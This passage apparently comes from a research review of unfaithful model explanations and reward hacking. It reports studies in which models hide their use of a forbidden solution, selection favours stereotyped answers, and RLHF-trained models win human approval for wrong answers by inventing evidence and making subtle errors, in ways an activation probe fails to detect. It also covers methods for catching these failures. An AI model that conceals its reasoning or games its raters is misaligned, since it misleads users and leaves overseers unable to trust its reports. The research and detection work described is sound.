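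Selecting among a model's responses can have a similar effect without any training. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. A reward model then chose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

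The published gaps imply that accuracy also rose without the solution in the prompt, from about 56% to 79%, so the reward model was partly choosing better work. The number of admissions fell by only about three across the 254 test questions. More importantly, almost none of the explanations disclosed the solution even before selection, and this was still true when the highest-scoring response was chosen.

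In a second test, the model had to choose a pronoun for a person with a given job and was told to avoid stereotypical choices. Selection raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7% to 72.4%. Ferreira and colleagues reduced misleading explanations by giving the reward model not only the text but also information about how the answer changed when they removed the forbidden cue.

A developer can also look for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so growing disagreement suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's score without improving its responses. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that both judges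 share.

### Human readers as checkers

Persuasive explanations can mislead people too. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), Steyvers and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that explanations sometimes make people rely more on a model's answer even when it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for responses that a second model predicts people will rate highly. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a separate experiment, programmers had ten minutes to assess code from another model, which had been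 rewarded when its code passed two simple tests.

Training made people approve more responses but barely improved correctness. If we treat correctness as unchanged, we can use the published figures for approval and readers' errors to work out how the extra approvals were split between correct and wrong responses. All changes below are in percentage points of all responses.

| Task and reward | Approval | Readers' errors | Approved wrong responses | Approved right responses |
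|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +11 | −5 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8 | +1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14 | 0 |

Almost all the extra approvals were for wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, readers also approved fewer right answers, and their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after.

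Feedback from the readers showed that the trained model misled them by selecting or inventing supporting evidence, building consistent arguments on false claims, and making subtle errors about cause and effect. The readers had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and with more time they would probably have caught more of the invented evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that reads a model's internal activations. It had detected planted flaws in another model with an AUROC of 0.993, but did no better than chance on these misleading answers.
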